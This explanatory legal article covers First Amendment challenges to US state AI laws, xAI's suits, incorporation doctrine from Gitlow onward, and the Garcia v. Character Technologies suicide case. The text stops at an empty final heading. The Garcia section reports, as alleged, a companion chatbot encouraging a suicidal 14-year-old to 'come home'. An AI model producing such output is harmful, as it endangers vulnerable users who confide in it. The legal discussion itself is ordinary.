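# Free speech limits on US state laws that regulate the outputs of frontier AI developers

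## How a free speech challenge to a state AI law works

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It originally limited only the federal government, but since *Gitlow v. New York* (1925) it has also applied to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, under a doctrine called incorporation. States have recently passed a series of artificial intelligence laws that affect speech. Some ban particular outputs, which are the text, images, sound or code that an AI model produces in response to a user. Others require companies to label outputs or publish facts and judgments about their models. Several apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. State law identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them.

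Developers have begun to challenge state AI laws in court. xAI, which makes the Grok models and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, has sued over laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. The outcomes depend on which free speech standard a law must meet and whether a company that builds a model can claim the same protection as a publisher. Much also depends on what the law requires, which varies considerably among the main state laws.

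| Demand | Law | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Do not output this | Minnesota's nudification law (2026) | Keep AI products from turning pictures of people into nude or sexual images |
| Do not output this | California AB 2655 and AB 2839 (2024) | Keep deceptive AI-made election content from spreading |
| Do not output this | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending |
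| Label this | California SB 243 (2025) | Tell users of companion chatbots that they are talking to an AI |
| Label this | California SB 942 (2024) | Mark AI-made images, video and audio as such |
| Disclose this fact | California AB 2013 (2024) | Post a summary of the data used in training |
| Publish this judgment | California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework and disclose risk assessments |
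| Publish this judgment | New York RAISE Act (2025) | Meet requirements similar to SB 53's |
| Do not release this model | RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Do not deploy a frontier model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

Colorado's law is the hardest to classify because its text concerns discrimination in decisions about people, while xAI's suit is partly about whether the law also influences a model's outputs.

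### Where a developer shapes an output

A chatbot normally generates a new answer to each question instead of looking up a stored one. Its language model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts as the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. When a user types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers, and nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

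The company can still influence the model's output in several ways. It chooses the training data. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on sample answers, or on ratings of its own answers, to make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It can also run filters, separate programs that block requests before they reach the model or outputs before they reach the user.

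In its suit against AB 2013, California's training-data law, xAI argued that the state was targeting the data to indirectly influence the viewpoints in its models' outputs. Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the statute's wording to suggest that, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A developer can change outputs for a single state. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that Grok had changed in Minnesota before a federal judge refused to block that state's law.

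### The questions a court asks

A free speech claim must challenge government action. The First Amendment does not usually restrain private companies, so a user whose request Grok refuses has no such claim against xAI. A statute counts as government action, and so does a prosecution under it. Less formal pressure can also count. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, notes that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing someone else's speech.

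The next question is whether the law regulates speech at all. Speech is a broad category that includes photographs, films and video games, the acts of creating and distributing them, and editorial judgment, which is the choice of what to include in a publication and how to arrange it. But a law that mainly restricts non-expressive conduct may escape First Amendment review altogether, so states have a reason to describe their laws as regulating products, services or professional practice.

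The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limits how far such descriptions help states. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, offered only talk therapy. State law allowed her to support a young client through a gender transition, but barred her from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado called this a rule about treatment, and the lower courts agreed, but eight justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for them that the question is whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand, whatever the state calls it and however much conduct it covers elsewhere. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought a law aimed mainly at medical treatment should not face heightened scrutiny just because it applies to a counselor's words.

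A developer will want to make the same argument about a chatbot that produces only text. A state can reply that Chiles was a person speaking, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech in that sense. Under *Chiles*, a state may still restrict speech that is integral to separately unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. It may also restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires applies to someone burning a flag. For laws that burden speech only incidentally, the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the Court as sometimes using intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to the weakest test.

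If the law does regulate speech, the court looks at how. Both compelling a company to speak and silencing it raise First Amendment questions, so a company can challenge a duty to post a safety plan as well as a ban on images. Some speech has little or no protection. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. A law confined to those categories generally faces only rational-basis review, which it passes if any reasonably conceivable set of facts could justify it. Even within those categories, a state may not single out messages it dislikes. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a ban on "fighting words" that covered only insults based on race, religion and a few other grounds.

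For protected speech, most of the argument is about whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on AI-generated jokes about politicians would be content-based. A ban on only jokes that mock the governor's party would be viewpoint discrimination, which the Court treats as the worst kind of content-based law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that laws compelling speech are usually content-based too, because an order to say something specific dictates content.

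A company can lose that advantage if the speech is commercial. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that does no more than propose a transaction, such as an advertisement. The Supreme Court has also defined it more broadly, as expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and the audience, and lower courts disagree about how far that definition reaches. An AI company's website notice about its training data falls in the disputed area. Courts do not always take these questions in the same order, and answering one sometimes makes another unnecessary.

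### The tests

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest, such as national security or the well-being of minors, and that the law is narrowly tailored to that interest. A law is not narrowly tailored if a less restrictive measure would serve the same purpose. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2004 to a federal law against posting material harmful to minors on commercial websites. It left an injunction against the law in place because the government had not ruled out that filtering software on home computers would protect children just as well. Few laws pass strict scrutiny. When a law discriminates by viewpoint, courts sometimes strike it down without applying the test.

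Intermediate scrutiny governs content-neutral laws. A law survives if it advances important governmental interests unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than those interests require. The state need not choose the option that restricts speech least. Rules on the time, place or manner of speech must also leave people ample other ways to communicate. The parties may dispute which test applies, as they did in *Paxton*, a challenge to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The challengers asked for strict scrutiny and Texas asked for rational-basis review. The Court rejected both and applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that Texas was using its established power to keep minors from material obscene to them and burdened adults only incidentally.

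Under either test, the state has to show a real problem. An interest that sounds important in the abstract may not be enough without evidence of concrete harm. This could make it harder for states to defend AI laws that address dangers nobody has yet seen.

Commercial speech has its own version of intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The Central Hudson test begins with a threshold: the state may generally ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns illegal activity. For everything else, the state must show that

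- its interest is substantial,
- the law directly advances that interest, and
- the law is not more extensive than necessary to serve it.

The Court has read "necessary" here to require a reasonable fit between the law and its aim, in proportion to the interest, but not a perfect one.

*Zauderer* review, named for a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is more lenient still and applies only to disclosures that the state requires. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and must concern the company's own products or services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing consumer deception or, in some courts, to another sufficient interest, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about whether this test applies outside misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that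 *Zauderer* governs, so the same notice requirement can have very different chances before different judges. Some lower courts are also unsure whether to apply strict or intermediate scrutiny to a disclosure that does not qualify.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

A plaintiff also has to decide how broadly to attack the law. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is invalid in general, and a win normally stops the state from enforcing it against anyone. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues only that the law is invalid for their own speech, and a win may leave the state free to enforce it against everyone else.

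A successful facial challenge can bring broader relief than an as-applied challenge, but the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that it has made facial challenges "hard to win". In a free speech case, the plaintiff must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its plainly legitimate ones. The Congressional Research Service reads *Moody* to mean that a court may have to identify every way the law could apply, choose and apply the right test for each application that affects protected speech, and then compare the results. This would take a lot of work for a statute that covers chatbots, image generators and coding tools.

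The Court reached opposite results when it made this comparison for two federal criminal laws. In 2010 it struck down a ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, because the ban could reach ordinary hunting videos and its impermissible applications far outnumbered its permissible ones. In 2023 it upheld a ban on encouraging or inducing illegal immigration, after reading the ban narrowly to cover mostly conduct or speech integral to crime.

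An as-applied challenge does not require a court to weigh a law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, but it limits the objections a company can raise. xAI brought an as-applied challenge to AB 2013 and also argued that the law was too vague to follow. xAI asked whether a developer must make disclosures for systems it licenses from others, but Judge Bernal declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems.

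### Why most rulings so far are predictions

Companies usually challenge a law before they are fined under it, on the theory that the threat of enforcement chills their speech. Because a case may take years, they usually ask at once for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law in the meantime. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, takes its test for granting one from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of equities is in its favor, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

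A ruling on a preliminary injunction is a forecast of how the case will end. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that these injunctions do not conclusively resolve a dispute, partly because judges issue them on less evidence and with less formal procedure than at trial. The Court gave the example of protesters in Florida who wanted to form a nude peace sign on a beach. They won a preliminary injunction the day after they sued, held their protest, and later lost the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly wrote in a March 2026 concurrence in a parental rights case, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the test uses the word "likely" because the assessment is preliminary.

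The forecast can also be close. Judge Bernal denied xAI an injunction against AB 2013 because he thought it had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but not a likelihood. He allowed that later evidence might show the law to be of limited use to consumers or broader than necessary.

Sometimes a judge rules on a preliminary injunction without predicting whether the free speech claim will succeed. Courts often treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable harm, so a plaintiff who shows likely success on the merits, the first factor, tends to meet the others too, but a plaintiff who delays can lose that advantage. Minnesota enacted its nudification law on May 7, 2026. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. He wrote that a company that genuinely feared irreparable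 harm would have acted sooner, and that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, as MLex reported in *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

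The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, had ruled similarly in February in a challenge to the state's ban on election deepfakes. Mary Franson, a state legislator, waited 16 months after that law passed before asking for an injunction, and the court held that the delay undercut any claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota could keep enforcing both laws while the lawsuits continued.

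## Gitlow v. New York and the extension of free speech to the states

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and for more than a century the Supreme Court read "Congress" literally. A state legislature could punish or compel speech without violating the federal Constitution. Under that rule, xAI would have no First Amendment claim against California, Colorado or Minnesota. The Court began to change the rule in Gitlow v. New York (1925), a case about a socialist newspaper, although it ruled against the newspaper's business manager.

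### The law before 1925

James Madison wanted the Bill of Rights to bind the states on a few points. In 1789 the House of Representatives passed a version of his proposal that would have stopped states from infringing freedom of speech, among other rights, but the Senate rejected it. In *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833), the Supreme Court held that the Bill of Rights did not bind the states. John Barron had sought compensation under the Fifth Amendment because the city had diverted streams, causing sand to build up around his wharf and make it useless. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the amendments "contain no expression indicating an intention to apply them to the state governments" (extract in Michigan State University's *Barron v. City of Baltimore (1833)*).

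The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, does restrict the states. One clause forbids them to abridge "the privileges or immunities of citizens of the United States", and another forbids them to deprive "any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Several of the amendment's sponsors in Congress said it would make the Bill of Rights binding on the states, and the first clause looks like the natural place for that. But in the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), a dispute over a butchering monopoly in New Orleans, the Court held 5–4 that the clause protects only rights that owe their existence to the federal government, such as the right to travel to the capital and petition it. In a 2010 gun case, *McDonald v. City of Chicago, 561 U.S. 742 (2010)*, the Court retold this history and acknowledged that many legal scholars now reject the 1873 reading, but left it in place.

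That left the due process clause, and as late as *Prudential Ins. Co. v. Cheek* (1922) the U.S. Supreme Court found no speech protection there either. The case concerned a Missouri disclosure law that required every corporation doing business in the state to give a departing employee, on request, a letter describing the job and truthfully stating why the employee had left. Robert Cheek sued the insurer Prudential for refusing to write one. Justice Mahlon Pitney upheld the law and wrote that the Constitution does not impose on the states any restrictions about "'freedom of speech' or the 'liberty of silence'", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Prudential Insurance Co. of America v. Cheek (1922)*. The vote was 6–3, according to Ballotpedia's *Prudential Insurance Company of America v. Cheek (1922)*, with Justices Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis in the majority. Under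 that ruling, a developer's free speech challenge to California's training-data law would have failed at the outset.

### Gitlow's conviction

New York passed its criminal anarchy law in 1902, the year after an anarchist assassinated President William McKinley. The law made it a felony to advocate overthrowing organized government by force, assassination of officials or any other unlawful means. It also covered anyone who printed, sold or knowingly circulated a text with that message. The state used it during the first Red Scare, when bombings, strikes and riots followed the Russian Revolution and the First World War. The Lusk Committee, a state investigative body, raided suspected Communists and Socialists, including Benjamin Gitlow, according to Teaching American History's *Gitlow v. New York*.

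The facts in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gitlow v. People of New York* (1925) were undisputed. Gitlow belonged to the Left Wing Section of the Socialist Party, a faction that found the party too moderate, and was business manager of the faction's paper, *The Revolutionary Age*. He arranged and paid for the printing of 16,000 copies of an issue containing the "Left Wing Manifesto", which called for mass political strikes to destroy the parliamentary state and replace it with a dictatorship of the proletariat. There was no evidence that the manifesto had any effect.

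The trial judge told the jury that a historical essay containing predictions would not be a crime, and that it could convict only if the manifesto advocated unlawful action. Gitlow's lawyers also asked for an instruction that the manifesto must urge "some definite or immediate act or acts" of force or illegality, and another that it must be reasonably likely to incite particular people. The judge refused both, and the jury convicted Gitlow.

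On appeal Gitlow argued that the "liberty" protected by the due process clause includes freedom of speech, and that a state may restrict speech only when it has some causal connection to an actual, attempted or likely harm. Justice Edward Sanford, writing for seven justices, dealt with the first point in one sentence. He wrote that the Court "may and do assume", for the purposes of the case, that the liberties the Fourteenth Amendment protects from the states include free speech and a free press. He dismissed Pitney's line in *Cheek*, then three years old, as an "incidental statement" that did not settle the question.

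Sanford only assumed that the First Amendment's protection applied to the states. He did not have to decide the question, because Gitlow lost either way. Accounts of the case often make the point sound firmer than it was. The National Constitution Center's *Gitlow v. New York (1925)*, for example, describes the Court as having concluded that the protection applied to the states.

He lost because of how the Court treated the second part. Sanford first read the statute as a ban on urging people to act, which left abstract doctrine alone, and he called the manifesto "the language of direct incitement". He then reasoned in two steps:

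- New York's legislature had decided that this class of speech was dangerous enough to punish. A court had to give that decision great weight and could reject it only if it was arbitrary or unreasonable.
- Once the statute was valid, it applied to every utterance in the class that was not too trivial to notice. Whether a particular pamphlet was likely to cause harm was "not open to consideration".

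Sanford wrote that the state did not have to wait for an uprising, since a single revolutionary spark might smoulder and then burst into a conflagration. Holmes had written in *Schenck v. United States* (1919) that the question "in every case" was whether words created a clear and present danger, but Sanford confined that test to laws that ban harmful acts without mentioning speech. Under such a law, a court had to judge for itself how dangerous the words were, because no legislature had done so. A state therefore got more deference when its law specified the speech to be punished. Modern law is close to the reverse, since such laws usually face strict scrutiny.

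Holmes dissented, joined by Brandeis. Although both had voted with the majority in *Cheek*, Holmes now wrote that the general principle of free speech "must be taken to be included in the Fourteenth Amendment". He would have applied the clear and present danger test, and thought it obvious that the small minority who shared Gitlow's views posed no present danger of overthrowing the government. He answered the claim that the manifesto was an incitement by writing, "Every idea is an incitement." He acknowledged that a charge of attempting to start an immediate uprising would have raised a different question, but New York had charged only the publication. Holmes also suggested that the states might have somewhat more latitude than Congress, an aside that remained influential for decades.

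### From deference to the Brandenburg test

*Gitlow*'s reasoning would greatly help a state defend an AI law today, because the legislature could find that a class of outputs was dangerous, and a developer could not then argue that the outputs in its own case were harmless. The Court applied the same reasoning in *Whitney v. California* (1927) when it upheld a woman's conviction for helping to organize a Communist party.

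It abandoned that approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television crew to a rally, where he said on film that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law whose wording closely resembled New York's: both punished advocacy of the "duty, necessity, or propriety" of unlawful means. The Court unanimously reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. Since then, a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if

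- the advocacy is directed to inciting or producing lawless action, which courts generally read as a requirement of intent,
- the lawless action is imminent, and
- the advocacy is likely to incite or produce it.

A state has to satisfy all three elements on the facts of the case. The Court applied the test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), reversing the conviction of an antiwar protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later". It held that, at worst, he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time. The test would almost certainly protect Gitlow's manifesto, since it urged a long revolutionary struggle and no evidence connected it to any imminent act.

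*Brandenburg* governs advocacy of lawbreaking, which is a small part of what a chatbot produces. For other protected speech, strict scrutiny has also largely replaced deference to legislatures with a requirement of proof. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors partly by citing studies that linked the games to aggression. The state argued that its legislature could make a predictive judgment based on competing studies. The Court held that California bore the risk of uncertainty and that ambiguous proof was not enough. A legislature's findings can still help a state show that a problem is real, but courts no longer treat them as conclusive.

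### How the assumption became a rule

Two years after *Gitlow*, in *Fiske v. Kansas* (1927), the Court ruled for the speaker for the first time in this line of cases. It reversed the conviction of Harold Fiske, an organizer for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. The state's only evidence of what the union advocated was the preamble to the union's constitution, which described a struggle between workers and employers but did not call for crime or violence. Justice Sanford, who had also written the *Gitlow* opinion, held that Kansas had infringed Fiske's "liberty" under the due process clause, but he did not name free speech as the liberty in question.

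In *Gitlow*, the Court had only assumed that the liberty protected by due process includes free speech. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes cited the case in *Stromberg v. California* (1931) and wrote that this "has been determined". *Stromberg* overturned a young camp counselor's conviction for raising a red flag in front of children each morning. Two weeks later, in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), Hughes wrote that the point was "no longer open to doubt". A Minnesota law allowed judges to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge had used it to close a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters, and the Court held 5–4 that this was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. By relying partly on free speech and a free press to strike down a state statute, the Court turned the assumption in *Gitlow* into a holding.

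The Court later applied other First Amendment rights to the states. *De Jonge v. Oregon* (1937), the case of a man convicted for helping to run a peaceful meeting organized by the Communist Party, extended freedom of assembly, which the Court had held in 1876 restricted only the federal government. *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940) extended the free exercise of religion. It overturned the convictions of Jehovah's Witnesses who had sought donations without a permit, and of one who had played passersby a record attacking Catholicism.

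### Whether states get more latitude than Congress

None of these decisions settled whether the right limited the states as strictly as it limited Congress. Holmes had suggested that it might limit the states less, and for some time other justices agreed.

Justice Robert Jackson took up the idea that the First Amendment does not apply in full to the states in his dissent in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952). The Court voted 5–4 to uphold a conviction under an Illinois law against defaming racial or religious groups, for distributing racist leaflets in Chicago. Jackson dissented because he thought the trial had lacked basic safeguards, such as a chance to have the jury consider whether the leaflets were likely to cause harm. But he also thought the Fourteenth Amendment protected only a general concept of free speech that was part of "ordered liberty", and left the states more room to punish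 libel than Congress had.

Justice John Marshall Harlan gave the most practical version of the argument in *Roth v. United States* (1957), which combined a federal obscenity prosecution with a California one. The majority upheld both convictions, but Harlan would have reversed only the federal one. He reasoned that states had the main responsibility for public morals and that a state's mistake did limited damage. If one state banned *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the state next door could still allow it, whereas a federal ban would remove the book from the whole country.

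A state could adapt Harlan's argument to defend an AI law by arguing that other states remain free to choose differently. How well the argument fits depends on whether a developer can change its product for one state, though this inference goes beyond what Harlan considered. A developer can filter outputs in one state, as xAI apparently did with Grok in Minnesota, but it cannot as easily train a separate frontier model for each state. A safety plan published online for California is also visible everywhere. A state law that affects how a developer trains its only model could therefore have some of the nationwide effect that worried Harlan about federal law.

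The Court rejected Harlan's view. *Malloy v. Hogan* (1964), a case about self-incrimination, held that incorporated rights bind the states by the same standards as the federal government. Justice William Brennan dismissed the alternative as a "watered-down, subjective version" of the Bill of Rights. Harlan kept dissenting on the point into the 1970s.

Chicago revived the argument in *McDonald* to defend its handgun ban, saying that conditions differ from place to place and that a uniform national right would stifle local experiments. Five justices endorsed the same-standards rule as a description of the Court's precedents, according to the text at Justia. Four of them rejected Chicago's argument in a part of Justice Samuel Alito's opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas did not join. They noted that the argument had failed each time Harlan made it, citing *Roth* first. Alito wrote that incorporation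 always restricts local variation and "limits (but by no means eliminates)" a state's ability to devise its own solutions. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented and would have allowed a right to differ in scope between the states and the federal government.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) stated most plainly that once a right is incorporated, there is "no daylight" between what it requires of the federal government and of a state. Police had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from Tyson Timbs, who had pleaded guilty to a drug offense with a maximum fine of $10,000. Indiana's highest court had refused to apply the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines to the states. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for eight justices, held that the ban did apply. At the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch had said "Really? Come on" in surprise that states were still contesting this in 2018, as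 quoted by Gorod and Frazelle in *Timbs v. Indiana*.

*Timbs* also rejected an argument that states might use to defend AI laws. Indiana argued that even if the ban on excessive fines was fundamental, its application to civil seizures of property was not. Ginsburg answered that the question is whether the right itself is fundamental, "not each and every particular application" of it. Her example was *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), which struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from common social media sites. The Court did not ask in that case whether free speech on social media was deeply rooted in American history. A state therefore cannot defeat a developer's claim by arguing that the freedom to run a chatbot has no historical roots. It can still argue that chatbot outputs are not speech, but courts would judge that argument under the same First Amendment that restricts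 Congress.

The same standard can still produce different results. Under the Court's obscenity test, juries apply the standards of their own community, so a film may be legal in one place and obscene in another. The federal government may also have stronger interests than a state in some cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a federal ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, and deferred to Congress and the executive branch on national security and foreign affairs. A state that justified an AI law by pointing to foreign military threats would probably get less deference, since national defense is not a state responsibility. Congress may therefore have more room than the states to restrict speech on those grounds, although Jackson and Harlan thought the states should have more room than Congress.

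### Why a company can use the right

Gitlow, Fiske and Stromberg were individuals, but companies can rely on the same line of cases because the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause protects any "person". The U.S. Supreme Court had already held in *Pembina Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888) that a private corporation counts as a person.

In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects the free speech of corporations against the states. Louisiana had imposed a 2 percent tax on the advertising revenue of publications that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to thirteen newspapers, but not to four slightly smaller dailies or 120 weeklies. Nine publishers, all corporations, sued to block it. Louisiana replied that the Fourteenth Amendment did not apply to corporations, which Justice George Sutherland called "only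 partly true". He wrote that a corporation is not a "citizen" under the privileges or immunities clause, but is a "person" under the due process and equal protection clauses. The Court struck down the tax as a calculated device to limit the circulation of information.

Laws on frontier developers also use a size threshold, so a developer might cite *Grosjean* against them. The comparison is limited because Sutherland relied heavily on the history of British newspaper taxes meant to suppress criticism of the Crown, and he said publishers still had to pay ordinary taxes. A state with a credible safety reason for its threshold would have a stronger defense than Louisiana had.

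*Grosjean* left open the possibility that only press companies had First Amendment rights. *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) removed most of that doubt. Massachusetts had made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money to influence a referendum unless the question materially affected their business, and the law declared that personal income tax questions never did. A group of companies wanted to campaign against such a tax, and the Court ruled for them 5–4. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the lower court should have asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, rather than whether corporations have First Amendment rights, and that speech about a public issue did not lose its protection because a bank was paying for it.

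Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting alone on the broadest ground, argued that a state creates a corporation and grants its powers, so it need not grant the power to speak about politics. His view has not prevailed, and it would help a state less against a developer incorporated elsewhere. xAI can therefore bring a free speech claim without showing that it is a newspaper, though the strength of that claim depends partly on whether it exercises editorial judgment as newspapers do.

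### What Justice Thomas's approach would change

Thomas agrees that the states must respect the Bill of Rights, but he would base that duty on the privileges or immunities clause, which the Court weakened in 1873. In *Timbs* he wrote that the due process clause "speaks only to 'process'" and cannot sensibly be the source of a right against excessive fines. Gorsuch wrote separately that the privileges or immunities clause "may well be" the better basis, though the choice of clause did not affect the outcome of the case.

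The choice of clause could matter a great deal to a corporate AI developer, but the effect has to be inferred because neither justice addressed it in *Timbs*. The privileges or immunities clause protects "citizens", and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Asbury Hospital v. Cass County* (1945), a case about a North Dakota limit on corporate farmland, that a corporation is not one. The clause also arose in a speech case, *Hague v. CIO* (1939), in which unions and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged Jersey City's restrictions on meetings and leaflets. Justice Owen Roberts relied on the clause in an opinion that only one other justice joined in full. He concluded that only the individual plaintiffs could sue, which excluded the ACLU because it was a corporation.

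If the Court protected free speech against the states only through the Privileges or Immunities Clause, and kept its definition of "citizen", which excludes corporations, xAI would lose its direct First Amendment claim against a state. It would keep its claim against Congress, because the First Amendment restricts Congress no matter who is speaking. The same disclosure rule could then be unconstitutional as a federal law but valid as a California one, which would bring back for companies the gap between federal and state limits that *Timbs* ruled out.

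The developer's users or employees could still sue in their own names if they were US citizens, perhaps by asserting a right to receive information. The developer itself could use the equal protection clause, which covers "persons". The Court relied on that clause in *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972), when it struck down a ban on picketing near schools that exempted labor disputes. This argument might work against a law that favored some messages over others, but it would probably do little against a law that equally required every large developer to publish a safety plan.

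This change seems unlikely soon. The four justices in the *McDonald* plurality saw no need to revisit the 1873 decision, and the Court could revive the privileges or immunities clause while still protecting speech under the due process clause. Thomas himself has not excluded companies from free speech protection in state cases. He joined the majority in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which sided with data companies and drug manufacturers and struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions and its use in marketing. In *McDonald*, he said he took no view on how his approach would affect noncitizens.

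### Lawsuits for damages and suits against attorneys general

States also regulate speech through tort law, the body of mostly judge-made rules that lets injured people sue for damages. In 1960, *The New York Times* ran an advertisement that raised money for Martin Luther King Jr. and contained several factual errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner who supervised the police, sued the paper for libel in an Alabama court, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

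In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Alabama Supreme Court's holding that the Fourteenth Amendment did not apply to a lawsuit between private parties. The Court reasoned that an Alabama court had applied a state rule restricting speech, and that it made no difference that the rule came from common law or that a private person had invoked it. The Court also held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court used the First Amendment to overturn a multimillion-dollar award for emotional distress against a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral.

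A developer can therefore raise a free speech defense when someone sues over a chatbot's output, even if the legislature has never passed a law about chatbots. The defense may fail, because tort law also covers false advertising, threats and much else that the First Amendment does not protect.

A developer that wants to challenge a statute before anyone enforces it generally cannot sue the state itself in federal court, because sovereign immunity bars private suits against a state without its consent. *Ex parte Young* (1908) allows the developer to sue the official who would enforce the statute. Minnesota had cut railroad rates and set penalties so severe that companies could hardly risk breaking the law to test it. Railroad shareholders obtained a federal order telling Edward Young, the state's attorney general, not to enforce the rates. He went to state court to enforce them anyway, and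 the federal judge held him in contempt. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling, reasoning that an official who enforces an unconstitutional law acts without the state's authority and so cannot share its immunity.

The reasoning involves a well-known fiction, since it treats the official as acting for the state under the Fourteenth Amendment but not for purposes of immunity. This reasoning is why xAI's suits name attorneys general, such as Rob Bonta in California and Philip Weiser in Colorado, as defendants. A plaintiff who sues this way can generally get an order against future enforcement but not damages from the state treasury, and the official must have some role in enforcing the law.

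That last requirement may let states avoid early challenges. In 2021 Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks and left enforcement to private lawsuits. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court held that abortion providers could not sue the state's attorney general to block the law, because he had no authority to enforce it. If a state relied solely on private lawsuits to enforce an AI law, a developer might have to wait to be sued before raising the First Amendment as a defense.

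## Whether a chatbot's answer is speech: Garcia v. Character Technologies

A private lawsuit in Florida led to the first court ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company ran Character.AI, an app on which people chat with bots that play characters. The facts in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida come from Garcia's complaint, which Judge Anne Conway had to take as true at that early stage.

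Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and mostly used it to talk with bots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn, quit the basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked one of the bots what it would think if he could come home right now. The bot's output was "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

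Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had once employed them and later supplied the company with computing power. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product, that the defendants had negligently created a foreseeable danger, and that they had failed to warn of it.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, quotes the company's argument that courts had "consistently" dismissed similar suits against media and technology companies, including suits over a minor's suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the bots' speech. Garcia replied that the amendment protects speech, not predictive text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

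### What the order decided

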